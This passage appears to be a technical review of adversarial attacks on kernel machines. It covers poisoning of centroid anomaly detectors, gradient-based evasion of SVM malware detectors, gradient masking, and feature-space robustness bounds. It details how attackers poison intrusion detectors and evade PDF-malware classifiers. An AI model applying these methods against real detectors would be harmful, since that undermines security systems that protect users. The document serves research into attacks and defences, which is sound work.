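Looking for the nearest pre-image of the ideal point would have given a worse result:

| Input | Distance from the ideal point | Does the detector accept it? | Progress, as a share of the ideal step |
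|---|---|---|---|
| 3.99 | 0.44 | no | none |
| 0.52 | 0.98 | yes | −7% |
| 1.72 | 1.05 | yes | 31% |
| −0.72 | 1.10 | yes | 25% |

The detector rejects the input nearest to the ideal point, and the second nearest pulls the centroid slightly away from the target. The most useful input is further from the ideal point than either, so an attacker who uses pre-image methods has to change what they optimise.

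Most of the 31% comes from the input being unlike the normal data, as the last row shows. The input −0.72 is on the opposite side of the data from the target and has almost no similarity to it, yet it achieves 25%. In feature space, a distant target lies mainly in the direction away from the normal data, and any unusual input that passes the test moves the centroid that way. The other six percentage points come from being closer to the target.

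A narrower kernel limits the attacker more. Suppose 100 training inputs are all many kernel widths apart, so that each has c(x) = 0.01, and the detector accepts any input with c(x) ≥ 0.005. For a distant target, the best input achieves about 0.5% of the ideal step. But this detector, like the narrow-kernel one described earlier, would also flag most new normal traffic.

### Reaching the target in several stages

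The attacker in the example can't get 4 accepted by repeating the first input, 1.72. However many times the attacker submits it, the detector's centre stays at least 1.273 from φ(4), and the detector accepts only points within its radius of 0.896. But each submission also changes which inputs the detector accepts, so the attacker can switch to a newly accepted input.

Suppose the detector has a window of ten, initially filled with five copies each of 0 and 1, and stores only its centre. If the attacker recalculates the best input after each submission, the sequence is

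1.72, 1.90, 2.09, 2.31, 2.54, 2.79, 3.05, 3.32, 3.60, 3.88.

After the tenth point, the detector accepts the input 4. The ideal attack needs a displacement of (1.339 − 0.896)/0.896 ≈ 0.494, which takes five points. So the lack of pre-images doubles the number of points needed here, although the first step alone suggested it would triple. Later steps are more effective because the centroid spreads over more varied inputs. This lowers ‖c‖², which reduces the similarity τ that the detector requires from 0.5 to 0.33.

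This factor of two depends on the target's position. Under a Gaussian kernel, all distant inputs are about equally far from the centroid, so five ideal points would also be enough for a target at 40. An attacker who needs real inputs has to cover the whole distance in steps. Each submission eventually advances the best input by about 0.39 widths, so reaching 40 takes roughly 100 submissions, about 20 times the ideal number. The attacker also needs valid inputs at each intermediate step. These always exist when the inputs are numbers, but there may be no valid request between a normal one and an exploit.

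### The web-traffic experiment

Kloft and Laskov support their claim of "a moderate constant cost factor" with an experiment on real web traffic. They recorded requests to a server at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST for ten days and drew 2,950 of them at random as normal data. The attacks were 69 instances of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security.

For each test, they trained a detector on 250 normal requests and set its radius to give a 0.1% false alarm rate on them. The detector discarded the nearest stored point after each update. They then poisoned it until it accepted one instance from each of the 20 exploit classes.

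Every attack succeeded after replacing between 2% and 35% of the training data, or about 5 to 88 requests. The displacement again grew linearly, at about half the theoretical rate for a detector that stores only its centre. Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower growth to the approximations needed for real byte sequences, including the requirement that every attack point have length 1. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), an earlier and shorter account of the work, reports the same reduction of roughly 50%.

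A factor of two is moderate, but Kloft and Laskov measured it with a linear 3-gram kernel, not a Gaussian one. They chose the linear kernel because it let them calculate directly with the 3-gram vectors, and it detected attacks almost as well as the Gaussian kernel. The linear kernel scored 0.987 and the best Gaussian kernel scored 0.989, on a measure that counts only performance at false alarm rates below 1% and gives a perfect detector a score of 1.

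The choice matters because joining strings can approximate a mixture of their points under the linear kernel. To estimate the benefit, we keep c, r and the target's position from the numerical example and let the attacker use any mixture of c and φ(A), rescaled to length 1. The best such point achieves 94% of the ideal step, compared with 31% under the Gaussian kernel. So in this example the unit-length requirement alone reduces the step by 6%, and most of the loss under the Gaussian kernel comes from the attacker's inability to use mixtures.

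Kloft and Laskov also simplified the search by replacing the space of 3-grams with a 256-dimensional approximation from kernel PCA. In their data, 250 directions preserved 99% of the variance of 1,000 normal requests. They calculated the attack point in this smaller space, rescaled it to length 1, and approximated it by joining training requests in suitable proportions. Joining requests this way avoids the hard problem of finding the best match to a k-gram profile.

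They justify joining training requests by saying that the optimal attack point is a weighted sum of the training points. But in their theorem, the sum may also include the direction a, and therefore the target. Training requests alone can't supply a 3-gram that occurs only in the exploit, which may partly explain the halved rate. Neither paper reports how long the constructed requests became or how far they fell from the ideal points.

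The experiment shows that missing pre-images did little to protect this detector, but not that the cost factor is constant for other kernels. Kloft and Laskov did not run the attack with a Gaussian kernel tuned for this traffic, though such a kernel might not have protected the detector much better. The best width for 3-grams was about 0.71, and normalised 3-gram vectors can be at most √2 apart, which is two widths. At that width, even requests with no 3-grams in common have a kernel value of 0.135, so no target is as isolated as the one at 40 in the earlier example.

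Kloft and Laskov's theoretical bounds hold despite the missing pre-images. They point out that ignoring the pre-image problem overestimates what the attacker can do, which is acceptable in a security analysis.

### Limiting the attacker's share of traffic

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. On a working server, normal requests also arrive and pull the centroid back. Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and is otherwise a normal point. Assume also that the mean of the normal points is the original centre, and that the detector accepts all the normal points.

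An ideal attack point adds 1/n to the displacement D, while a normal point subtracts D/n on average. These effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement can never exceed

ν/(1 − ν).

Kloft and Laskov prove that after i points, from the attacker and others together, it equals

(1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ) · ν/(1 − ν).

The factor in front rises from 0 towards 1, so the displacement approaches the limit without reaching it. They also prove that random variation around this average disappears as the window grows.

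To reach a target that needs a displacement of D, the attacker must therefore control a share of at least D/(1 + D). For the easiest of the 20 exploits, D is 0.058, which gives 5.5%. For the hardest it is 0.179, which gives 15.2%. These values match the critical shares that Kloft and Laskov list, although their text rounds the range to 5–20%. With a smaller share, the average displacement stays too small however long the attack lasts. (The 2012 paper prints this condition with the inequality reversed.)

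The attack also takes longer when the attacker supplies only part of the data. With n = 1,000 and an attacker share of 16%, a displacement of 0.18 takes about 3,450 requests, of which the attacker sends about 550. An attacker who supplied all the data would need 180 requests.

Missing pre-images would raise the required share further. If every available input gave only a fraction q of the ideal step, the attacker would need a share of D/(q + D):

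| Progress per input | Share needed for the easiest exploit | Share needed for the hardest exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal step | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| 50% of the ideal step | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| 31% of the ideal step | 15.8% | 36.6% |

The 50% row uses the rate from the web-traffic experiment, and the 31% row uses the first step of the Gaussian example. The fraction q can change during an attack, so the last two rows are only rough estimates. They still show that a small q only increases the number of inputs required when the attacker supplies all the data, but can put a target permanently out of reach when normal traffic pulls the centroid back.

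Kloft and Laskov tested the critical shares in simulations against a detector that stores only its centre. The hardest exploit succeeded when the attacker controlled 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%, and the predicted critical share was 15.2%. The easiest succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%. These results support the formula, but they are probably weak evidence about real inputs, because the simulation seems to have placed the attack points almost ideally in feature space. To reach a displacement of 0.18 with a 16% share, each attack point must make about 95% of the ideal progress. At half the ideal progress, as in the web-traffic experiment, the displacement would have levelled off at 0.095.

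An attacker needs a lot of traffic to control 15% of the requests to a busy website, but may need very little on a quiet one. The limit also assumes that the average of the normal data stays the same. In practice normal traffic changes, and a drift towards the attacker's target would let the attack succeed with a smaller share. Kloft and Laskov themselves consider limiting the attacker's share of traffic insufficient protection on its own.

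### Halting updates when false alarms rise

The previous limit also assumes that the detector accepts every normal input throughout the attack. But as the sphere moves, some normal inputs may fall outside it. The detector then discards them, so they no longer pull the centroid back, and the attack speeds up.

Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false alarm rate. If it exceeds a threshold α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state or stops updating. They prove that the expected displacement is then at most

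(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With α = 0.5% and an attacker's share of 15%, this gives 0.182, compared with 0.176 if the detector accepts all normal inputs. The rule therefore preserves most of the protection that comes from normal traffic. An attacker with a large enough share can still reach the target before the false alarm rate gets too high.

The false alarm threshold also has to allow for ordinary variation. Kloft and Laskov varied the share of poisoned data up to about 25% and recorded the highest false alarm rate within 10,000 updates. From this they chose a threshold of 0.5%, which would not keep interrupting normal operation. They suggest storing new data for, say, 24 hours and estimating the false alarm rate before updating the detector with it.

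The proof requires normal data to be symmetric around the original centre along the direction of the attack. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that this may be false for Gaussian kernels. For a distant target, a normal input's position along that direction depends mainly on c(x). Many normal inputs may have similar, high values of c(x) while a few unusual ones have much lower values, which would make the distribution lopsided. Their experiments agreed with the bound, but those too used the linear kernel.

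Missing pre-images can also make an attack easier to notice. In the ten-step Gaussian example, the detector first accepted the target after the tenth submission, but it also began to reject the input 0, which made up half of its original data. To catch the attack in time, the operator would have had to check the tenth update before applying it. The ideal attack would have reached the target in five steps with both original inputs still inside the sphere.

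## Attacks that search the input space directly

In the ten-step poisoning of a Gaussian centroid detector, the attacker chose the accepted input that moved the centroid furthest, which worked better than trying to match the ideal point. The main objection to treating the pre-image problem as a defence is that an attacker seldom needs one exact point in feature space. Any harmful input on the accepted side of the decision boundary is enough to evade a classifier, and any input that raises the classifier's error is enough to poison it. The best point in feature space may have no pre-image, but this protects the detector only if every input available to the attacker is also too weak for the attack to succeed.

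### Following the score downhill

A support vector machine gives an input x the score

f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼyⱼk(x, sⱼ) + b,

and here a positive score means that the detector flags x as malicious. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the gradient of the score is

∇f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼyⱼk(x, sⱼ)(sⱼ − x) / σ².

Each difference sⱼ − x has as many components as x, so the gradient is a direction in which the attacker can change the input. A small step against the gradient lowers the score. In this step, harmless support vectors, for which yⱼ is −1, pull x towards them, and malicious ones push it away. Support vectors many kernel widths from x have almost no influence.

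The chain rule shows why the attacker never has to invert φ. In feature space the score is ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ + b, where w = Σⱼ αⱼyⱼφ(sⱼ). A feature-space adversary would move φ(x) straight against w, which usually leads off the surface of realisable points. Differentiating the score with respect to the i-th number in x gives

∂f/∂xᵢ = ⟨w, ∂φ(x)/∂xᵢ⟩.

The vectors ∂φ(x)/∂xᵢ are tangent to the surface at φ(x), so the gradient depends only on the component of w tangent to the surface at that point. Each step gives the attacker a new input x′, so φ(x′) is realisable by definition.

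Suppose that σ = 1 and b = 0, with one malicious support vector at 0 and one harmless support vector at 2, each with weight 1. The input 0 has a score of 0.865, and the boundary is at x = 1. If the attacker starts from 0 and subtracts the gradient at each step, the first three steps reach 0.27, 0.92 and 2.12, and the detector accepts the third input.

In feature space, the boundary point nearest to φ(0) is the mean of φ(0) and φ(2), which is 0.658 away. It has no pre-image, and even the input that best approximates it, 1, maps to a point 0.595 away from it. The attacker does not need to reach this point, since the detector accepts every input above 1. But because it has no pre-image, the attacker must move 0.887 in feature space to reach the boundary instead of 0.658, about 35% further. This could stop an attacker who can make only small changes.

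### Poisoning a support vector machine

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, applied gradients to training data. They criticised earlier attacks on non-linear kernels, including the one by Kloft and Laskov, for constructing attack points only in feature space. They called this a strong disadvantage for the attacker, who has to produce actual inputs. (Laskov worked on both papers.)

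In their attack, the attacker adds a labelled point x_c to the training set and wants the retrained machine to do badly on a separate validation set. The quantity to maximise is the hinge loss,

L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖf(xₖ)),

where the xₖ are the validation inputs and f is the score after training with x_c included. Moving x_c changes each f(xₖ) directly, through k(xₖ, x_c). It also changes f(xₖ) indirectly, because retraining adjusts the weights and the threshold.

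The indirect effect looks hard to compute, but training leaves a useful set of equations. Every support vector exactly on the margin satisfies yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1. If x_c moves so little that the same training points stay on the margin, these equations must remain true, and differentiating them gives a system of linear equations for the changes in the weights and threshold. The resulting gradient depends on the position of x_c only through derivatives of kernel values. For a Gaussian kernel these are

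∂k(xᵢ, x_c)/∂x_c = k(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c) / σ².

An attacker who faces a different kernel replaces this line and keeps the rest of the method.

The attacker copies an example from the class under attack and flips its label. The search then moves the copy in small steps up the gradient of the attack objective, retraining the classifier after each step. If the copy is too close to the boundary, it can end up with zero weight. Moving it then no longer changes the classifier, and the search stops.

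Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tested the method on three pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0) from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel pictures. Each machine learned from 100 pictures, and the attacker used 500 more for validation. In the runs they show, a single poisoned picture raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping a picture's label without altering the picture itself raised the error rate much less. The attack also changed the pictures visibly, for example by straightening the lower part of the 7 until it resembled a 1.

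The digit experiments used only the linear kernel, whose feature space is the input space, so they involved no pre-image problem. The researchers tested the Gaussian kernel only on artificial points in the plane, with 25 training points per class, where the search found what they call a reasonably good local maximum. The derivation shows that the attack also applies to non-linear kernels, but the researchers didn't measure how much damage it does to them on real data.

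The attacker in this analysis also knows the training data and chooses the label of the poisoned point, but could not choose the label if a spam filter learned from its users' own labels. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also left open how to turn feature values back into a real email or file.

### From poisoning to evasion

A year later, several of the same researchers applied the method to deployed classifiers. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues minimised the score by gradient descent while keeping the altered input within a set distance of the original. By then they described the 2012 attack as using a technique to "overcome the pre-image problem". A follow-up chapter, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), traces the approach to Golland's "discriminative directions", an earlier technique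 for finding the input changes that most affect a kernel classifier's output.

Their main test was a detector of malicious PDF files that counts how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a file. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, but adding one is easy, so they allowed the attacker only to raise counts. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and set the detector to give false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade a linear support vector machine almost every time, but evading one with a Gaussian kernel took more.

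The attack also worked without knowledge of the exact model. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute classifier on 100 files that the target detector had labelled, then ran the gradient search against the substitute. The resulting files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than files made with knowledge of the exact model.

Far from all the training data, every Gaussian kernel value is close to zero, so the score approaches b. If b is negative, the detector accepts anything sufficiently unlike its training data, and the search only has to move away from the malicious examples. If b is positive, the search has to get close to harmless examples, but far from the data the gradient is too small to guide it toward them.

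Biggio and colleagues dealt with empty regions by adding a term that rewards similarity to known harmless files. The attacker then minimises

F(x) = f(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n harmless examples, h is the width of the bumps and λ sets how much the term counts. This made attacks on the linear machine less efficient, because it diverted them from the shortest route. But it significantly raised the success rate against one of the Gaussian machines, and it mattered even more against neural networks. With plain gradient descent, the neural networks had seemed much the most robust of the classifiers. The reason was that their scores were almost flat around many malicious files, so the search barely started.

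Such attacks later became routine. Wu, Hu and Gu (2021) note in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* that the standard attacks on neural networks, whether or not they use gradients, also apply to kernel machines.

### How a search can fail when an attack exists

Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum where the detector still flags the input. It can also produce points that violate constraints on valid inputs. Keyword counts, for example, must be whole numbers, so Biggio and colleagues suggest choosing the permitted neighbour whose change best matches the gradient. This works because an attacker can easily add a keyword to a file. For harder features such as n-grams, they propose editing the real object at every step so that its features come as close as possible to the next point of the search. The attacker then faces the difficulty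 of finding a matching object at each step, although a rough match may be enough.

Gradients are especially likely to vanish with narrow Gaussian kernels. In the example with support vectors at 0 and 2, suppose the operator reduces σ from 1 to 0.25. The boundary stays at x = 1, and the detector still accepts every input above it. But for an attacker who starts from −0.1, the gradient now depends almost entirely on the malicious support vector at 0, because the harmless one's contribution is about 10¹⁴ times smaller. The first step leads to −1.58, further from the boundary. The score there is about two billionths, still positive, and the gradient is so small that the search effectively stops. With σ = 1, the same search crosses the boundary in three steps. The narrow kernel still doesn't make the detector safer, because an attacker who tried 1.5 would get through.

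Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured this effect on real data. They trained support vector machines with Gaussian kernels of different widths to tell two digits apart, and counted an attack as successful if gradient descent changed the verdict within 30 steps. The results for the digits 3 and 4 from MNIST, with their kernel parameter converted to σ, were:

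| Kernel width σ | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Attacks that turned a 3 into a "4" | Attacks that turned a 4 into a "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 4.5 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 3.2 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 2.0 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

From the table alone, a narrow kernel looks like an excellent defence that doesn't reduce accuracy. Han and Rubinstein concluded that carefully reducing the kernel width can make a machine much more robust to gradient descent.

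Han and Rubinstein also tried a different search on kernel machines that distinguish all ten digits by computing a score for each and choosing the highest. Ordinary gradient descent lowers the leading score, but under a narrow kernel it often lowers the runner-up too, so their order doesn't change. Han and Rubinstein instead followed the gradient of the leading score divided by the runner-up. On the same kind of MNIST machine, with σ = 1, this raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%, and the changes to the pictures were about as large as in the earlier successful attacks.

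The one-dimensional example shows why division helps. Suppose the bumps at 0 and 2 are the scores of two classes. With σ = 0.25, the first score divided by the second is e^(32 − 32x), which falls as x increases, wherever the search starts. Each bump shrinks very fast, but division cancels the decay they share, which leaves the search a clear direction to follow.

The new search did less well on the USPS digits, where it succeeded 71.2% of the time against 38.2% for gradient descent. The runner-up's score was always negative on these digits, which makes the ratio a poor guide. The search also doesn't work when there are only two classes, so there is no corrected version of the table above. But the MNIST result shows that a low success rate can result from a weak search and be little evidence that the classifier is robust.

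*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, reports that an early attack that made malicious files resemble harmless ones usually evaded tree-based classifiers, but not support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel. Gradient-based attacks later evaded an ensemble of support vector machines completely.

### Testing without gradients

Researchers speak of gradient masking when a model's gradients are so small or misleading that gradient attacks fail even though successful inputs are nearby. A standard check is to attack the model again without using its gradients. One such method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), estimates the slope from the model's outputs. If L is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, the method draws a list Δ of random +1s and −1s and computes

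((L(x + aΔ) − L(x − aΔ)) / 2a) · Δ

for a small number a. It averages this over several random lists and moves x in the resulting direction.

SPSA has less information than an attack that computes the exact gradient, so it should normally do worse. If it does better, the exact gradients were misleading. If it does worse, that is weaker evidence that the gradients were reliable, because SPSA is also a local search. In the example with σ = 0.25, it would compare inputs just above and just below −0.1, find the same slope as the exact gradient and move in the same wrong direction, so both attacks would miss the input 1.5. A stronger test would also vary the starting points and the quantity that the search tries to change, as Han and Rubinstein did.

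### The 2026 comparison with neural networks

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger set of tests. They compared kernel classifiers trained with three different losses: kernel ridge regression (squared error), support vector machines (hinge loss) and kernel logistic regression (logistic loss). Each used either a Gaussian kernel or a Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖/σ).

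The neural networks were fully connected networks, LeNet (a small image network) and WideResNet (a much larger one). Yadav and colleagues also used adversarial training on some models, training them on inputs that an attack had altered to cause errors. Most comparisons used three sets of small greyscale images: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits).

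For the main tests, the attacker could change every pixel by up to ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yadav and colleagues ran two gradient attacks, one with 100 fixed-size steps and one that adapts its step size, and reported whichever left the lower accuracy. For KMNIST at ε = 40/255, which allows a change of 40 brightness levels out of 255, they give these figures:

| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
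| Gaussian kernel logistic regression | 73.4% |
| LeNet with adversarial training | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network with adversarial training | 20.1% |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel ridge regression | 12.5% |
| Laplacian kernel logistic regression | 12.5% |
| Laplacian support vector machine | 11.4% |
| LeNet | 4.1% |
| WideResNet | 0.05% |

(An appendix gives the Gaussian support vector machine only 3.9% at the same ε.)

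The gap at ε = 40/255 is very large, especially since the logistic model had no adversarial training. But the adversarially trained networks were trained against changes of at most 16/255 on this dataset, so this test is far outside their training range. Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest change that would fool each model on individual pictures. For the median KMNIST picture, fooling the logistic model took nearly twice as large a change as fooling the adversarially trained networks, a less dramatic difference than the one in the table.

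The kernel logistic model also makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures than almost all the others. On FashionMNIST its clean accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 90.5% for LeNet and 93.6% for WideResNet. At ε = 8/255 the order reversed, with 72.3% for the logistic model, 26.9% for LeNet and 0.02% for WideResNet. On QMNIST, LeNet was slightly ahead both on clean pictures and at 8/255, where it scored 96.4% against 95.7%. The logistic model led there only under larger changes. Adversarial training made it more robust but further reduced its clean accuracy on FashionMNIST.

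### A robust score that was false

Yadav and colleagues used SPSA to check for gradient masking, and the check exposed one clear failure. Random feature classifiers replace a kernel with an average over many waves of random frequency, which makes them cheaper to run on large datasets. On KMNIST, a Laplacian version with 50,000 features scored as follows:

| ε | Accuracy under the gradient attack | Accuracy under SPSA |
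|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 4/255 | 85.8% | 56.3% |
| 12/255 | 83.6% | 15.3% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

At a perturbation of 40/255, this model does worse than guessing among ten classes, yet an evaluation based on gradients would have ranked it among the most robust in the study. Yadav and colleagues attribute the failure of gradients to the model's random frequencies, which for a Laplacian kernel come from a distribution that often produces extreme values. A wave of very high frequency rises and falls within a tiny distance, so its slope at one input indicates almost nothing about its value a few brightness levels away. SPSA is less affected because it compares outputs at two separate inputs.

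SPSA was the weaker attack on ordinary kernel machines, and Yadav and colleagues took this to mean that there was no gradient masking. For example, Gaussian logistic regression on FashionMNIST at ε = 8/255 had 78.5% accuracy under SPSA and 72.3% under the gradient attack. But their table for this model covers only FashionMNIST and QMNIST, and the model's 73.4% was on KMNIST. The false 71.2% for random features was also on KMNIST at the same ε, so the 73.4% deserves its own check.

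Yadav and colleagues cite Han and Rubinstein's work on narrow kernels, but the attacks they list also leave out the search based on a ratio of scores, a gap that SPSA would not fill. They acknowledge that attacks tuned for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, but they think this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces. Smoothness alone isn't much reassurance, since the score in the one-dimensional example is smooth and the search still goes the wrong way.

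### Results on harder and more constrained data

The advantage of kernel machines is less consistent beyond small greyscale images. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues tested only five two-class problems, such as deer against trucks. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks in four of the five, by up to 4%. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines when the attack limited the total size of the change, and better when it limited the change per pixel. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless describe kernel machines as consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

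On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, one Gaussian kernel machine classified 62.6% of unaltered pictures correctly. Turning it into a recursive feature machine, which adapts the kernel to the data, raised this to 82.5%. But under attack at ε = 8/255, the adapted version's accuracy was 21.3%, lower than the original's 34.4%.

Tests on tabular data come closer to the conditions of a real detector, because an altered record has to remain valid. For these, Yadav and colleagues used CaFA, the rule-obeying attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues. With the smallest changes they tried, the accuracy on records that still obeyed the rules was:

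| Dataset | Fully connected network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 42.0% | 31.1% | 63.5% |
| Bank marketing | 84.3% | 85.7% | 75.0% |
| Adult (census records) | 64.2% | 51.2% | 38.0% |

No model did best in every test. The plain kernel machine was the easiest to fool on the phishing data, the only security task among the three.

### Do missing pre-images explain the robustness?

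The experiments don't isolate the geometry of the Gaussian kernel as the cause of the 73.4%, and some of them are evidence against this explanation. The geometry is a possible cause because an attacker can reach so few of the points in the kernel's feature space.

With a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel of any width, a weighted sum over two or more distinct inputs has no exact pre-image. This holds for all five kernel machines in the KMNIST table, so it cannot explain why one kept 73.4% accuracy and the others kept between 11% and 17%. Changing the Gaussian machine's training loss from logistic to squared error and retuning its width, with no other changes, lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 12.5%.

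Neural networks can have missing pre-images too. When a layer has more units than the input has numbers, most combinations of unit values have no matching input. LeNet and WideResNet still lost almost all their accuracy under attack.

The attacks were also large enough to move a picture far in feature space, though not in every direction. Changing each of the 784 pixels by up to 40/255 can move a picture by a Euclidean distance of up to 4.4. Yadav and colleagues tried kernel widths from 0.5 to 4 for the logistic model. A change of 4.4 moves the feature-space point by 0.95 at a width of 4 and by 1.35 at a width of 2, where the maximum possible distance is 1.414.

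Other explanations fit the results at least as well. Yadav and colleagues found that less smooth kernels were more robust on three of four datasets. With the Laplacian kernel, a smaller width generally improved accuracy under strong attacks but reduced it on clean pictures. With a Gaussian kernel, the effect of width varied more between datasets. Penalizing complexity more heavily during training also helped against large changes to the pictures on some datasets. Yadav and colleagues suggest that kernel machines may have a flatter loss surface. That could mean the verdict really changes slowly as the input changes, or only that a local search gets little guidance.

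One could measure how much missing pre-images contribute by comparing the smallest change in feature space that alters a single trained model's classification with the smallest such change that an actual input can produce. In the example with support vectors at 0 and 2, these distances were 0.658 and 0.887. Yadav and colleagues measured only changes to inputs, so their results don't give this difference for any of their models.

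## Using an unrestricted feature-space adversary as a worst case

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because a better search might succeed. A proof gives firmer assurance and is easiest to obtain against a feature-space adversary, who can move φ(x) by any vector of length up to δ. The result also covers an input-space attacker whose changes move φ(x) by no more than δ. Like Kloft and Laskov's poisoning bounds, it remains valid even if it overestimates what the attacker can do.

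### The inclusion argument

Suppose that an attacker changes x to x + Δx, and that this moves the feature-space point by at most δ. Let

d = φ(x + Δx) − φ(x).

This vector has length at most δ, so the feature-space adversary can choose it too. By the reproducing property, f(x + Δx) = ⟨f, φ(x) + d⟩, so the model gives the same score in both cases. If y is the correct value and the loss is the squared error, it follows that

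max (y − f(x + Δx))² ≤ max (y − ⟨f, φ(x) + d⟩)².

The left side ranges over input changes that move the feature-space point by at most δ, and the right side over all vectors d of length at most δ. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof for squared loss, but it works for any loss and any kernel.

For a classifier with score f(x) + b, the distance from φ(x) to the decision boundary is |f(x) + b|/‖f‖. An input change that moves φ(x) by less than this distance can't change the verdict. In the earlier example with σ = 1 and support vectors at 0 and 2, the input 0 has a score of 0.865 and ‖f‖ is 1.315, so the formula gives a distance of 0.658 without any search.

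### The worst case in closed form

The feature-space adversary's best move also has a simple formula. Moving φ(x) by d changes the score by ⟨f, d⟩, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

|⟨f, d⟩| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖d‖ ≤ δ‖f‖.

The error |y − f(x)| can therefore grow by at most δ‖f‖. The adversary achieves this by choosing d = δf/‖f‖ if the score is already too high, and the opposite vector if it is too low. The worst squared loss is exactly

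(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

For example, if the correct value is 1, the model predicts 0.7, ‖f‖ = 2 and δ = 0.1, then the worst loss is (0.3 + 0.2)² = 0.25, compared with 0.09 without an attack.

The same step gives the worst-case hinge loss of a support vector machine. For an example with label y and score f(x) + b, the ordinary loss is max(0, 1 − y(f(x) + b)), and the adversary can raise it to max(0, 1 − y(f(x) + b) + δ‖f‖). Wu and colleagues used this formula in 2021 to train support vector machines against a feature-space adversary.

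In both formulas, the adversary's power depends on the model only through ‖f‖. Training methods for kernel machines already penalise ‖f‖ to avoid overfitting, so they also limit this adversary.

### Regularisation as robustness

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, made this connection exact. They gave the adversary a total budget c to spend on moving the training points in feature space. With a budget of 10, for instance, the adversary could move ten points by 1 each or a thousand points by 0.01 each. Xu and colleagues proved that the worst total hinge loss is then

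c‖f‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(f(xᵢ) + b)),

provided that no hyperplane in feature space separates the two classes perfectly.

Moving a point by some distance raises its hinge loss by at most that distance times ‖f‖, so the whole budget can add at most c‖f‖. If the classes are not separable, every hyperplane has at least one training point on the wrong side or on the boundary. That point already has a positive loss, so using the whole budget to move it in the worst direction adds exactly c‖f‖.

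An ordinary support vector machine penalises ‖f‖² instead of ‖f‖, but the two versions have the same solutions if one adjusts the penalty strength. Xu and colleagues conclude that the standard machine is implicitly robust to changes in feature space.

However, the images of distinct inputs under a Gaussian kernel are linearly independent, so a hyperplane can separate them whatever their labels. Xu and colleagues point out that the formula is then only an upper bound. If every training point lies far enough beyond the margin, the adversary can use the whole budget without raising the loss.

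The theorem also concerns only the total loss on the training set, so certifying a new input still requires calculating its distance from the boundary.

### Converting feature-space distance to input distance

An operator usually wants to know how far an attacker can change the input itself. For the Gaussian kernel written as k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), where γ = 1/(2σ²), the distance formula gives

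‖φ(x + Δx) − φ(x)‖² = 2 − 2exp(−γ‖Δx‖²).

This is at most δ² exactly when exp(−γ‖Δx‖²) ≥ 1 − δ²/2. Taking logarithms gives

‖Δx‖² ≤ (1/γ) · ln(2/(2 − δ²)).

For small δ, the largest permitted input change is about δσ. If δ is √2 or more, any input change is permitted, because two inputs are always less than √2 apart in feature space.

In the support vector machine example, δ = 0.658 converts to an input change of 0.698. The true boundary is 1 away from the input, so the guarantee covers about 70% of the safe distance. Narrowing the kernel from σ = 1 to 0.25 leaves the boundary where it is but reduces the guaranteed distance to 0.19. The failed gradient attacks made this narrow kernel look more robust than it is, but the guaranteed distance never exceeds the true distance to the boundary.

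Ribeiro and colleagues give a table of such conversions, but their formula for the Gaussian kernel contains δ where the derivation above gives δ². Their appendix defines the kernel distance as ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ and then sets it equal to 2 − 2k(x, x′), which is its square. As a result, an input change of the size they print moves the feature-space point by √δ, not δ. With σ = 1, the effect is:

| δ | Correct input radius | Printed input radius | Feature-space move at the printed radius |
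|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.320 | 0.316 |
| 0.5 | 0.517 | 0.759 | 0.707 |

Anyone who used the printed formula with δ = 0.01 would think the model was safe against input changes ten times larger than the guarantee covers. The table's entries for the exponential and Laplacian kernels have the same error. Xu and colleagues had already published a conversion with the square root in the right place.

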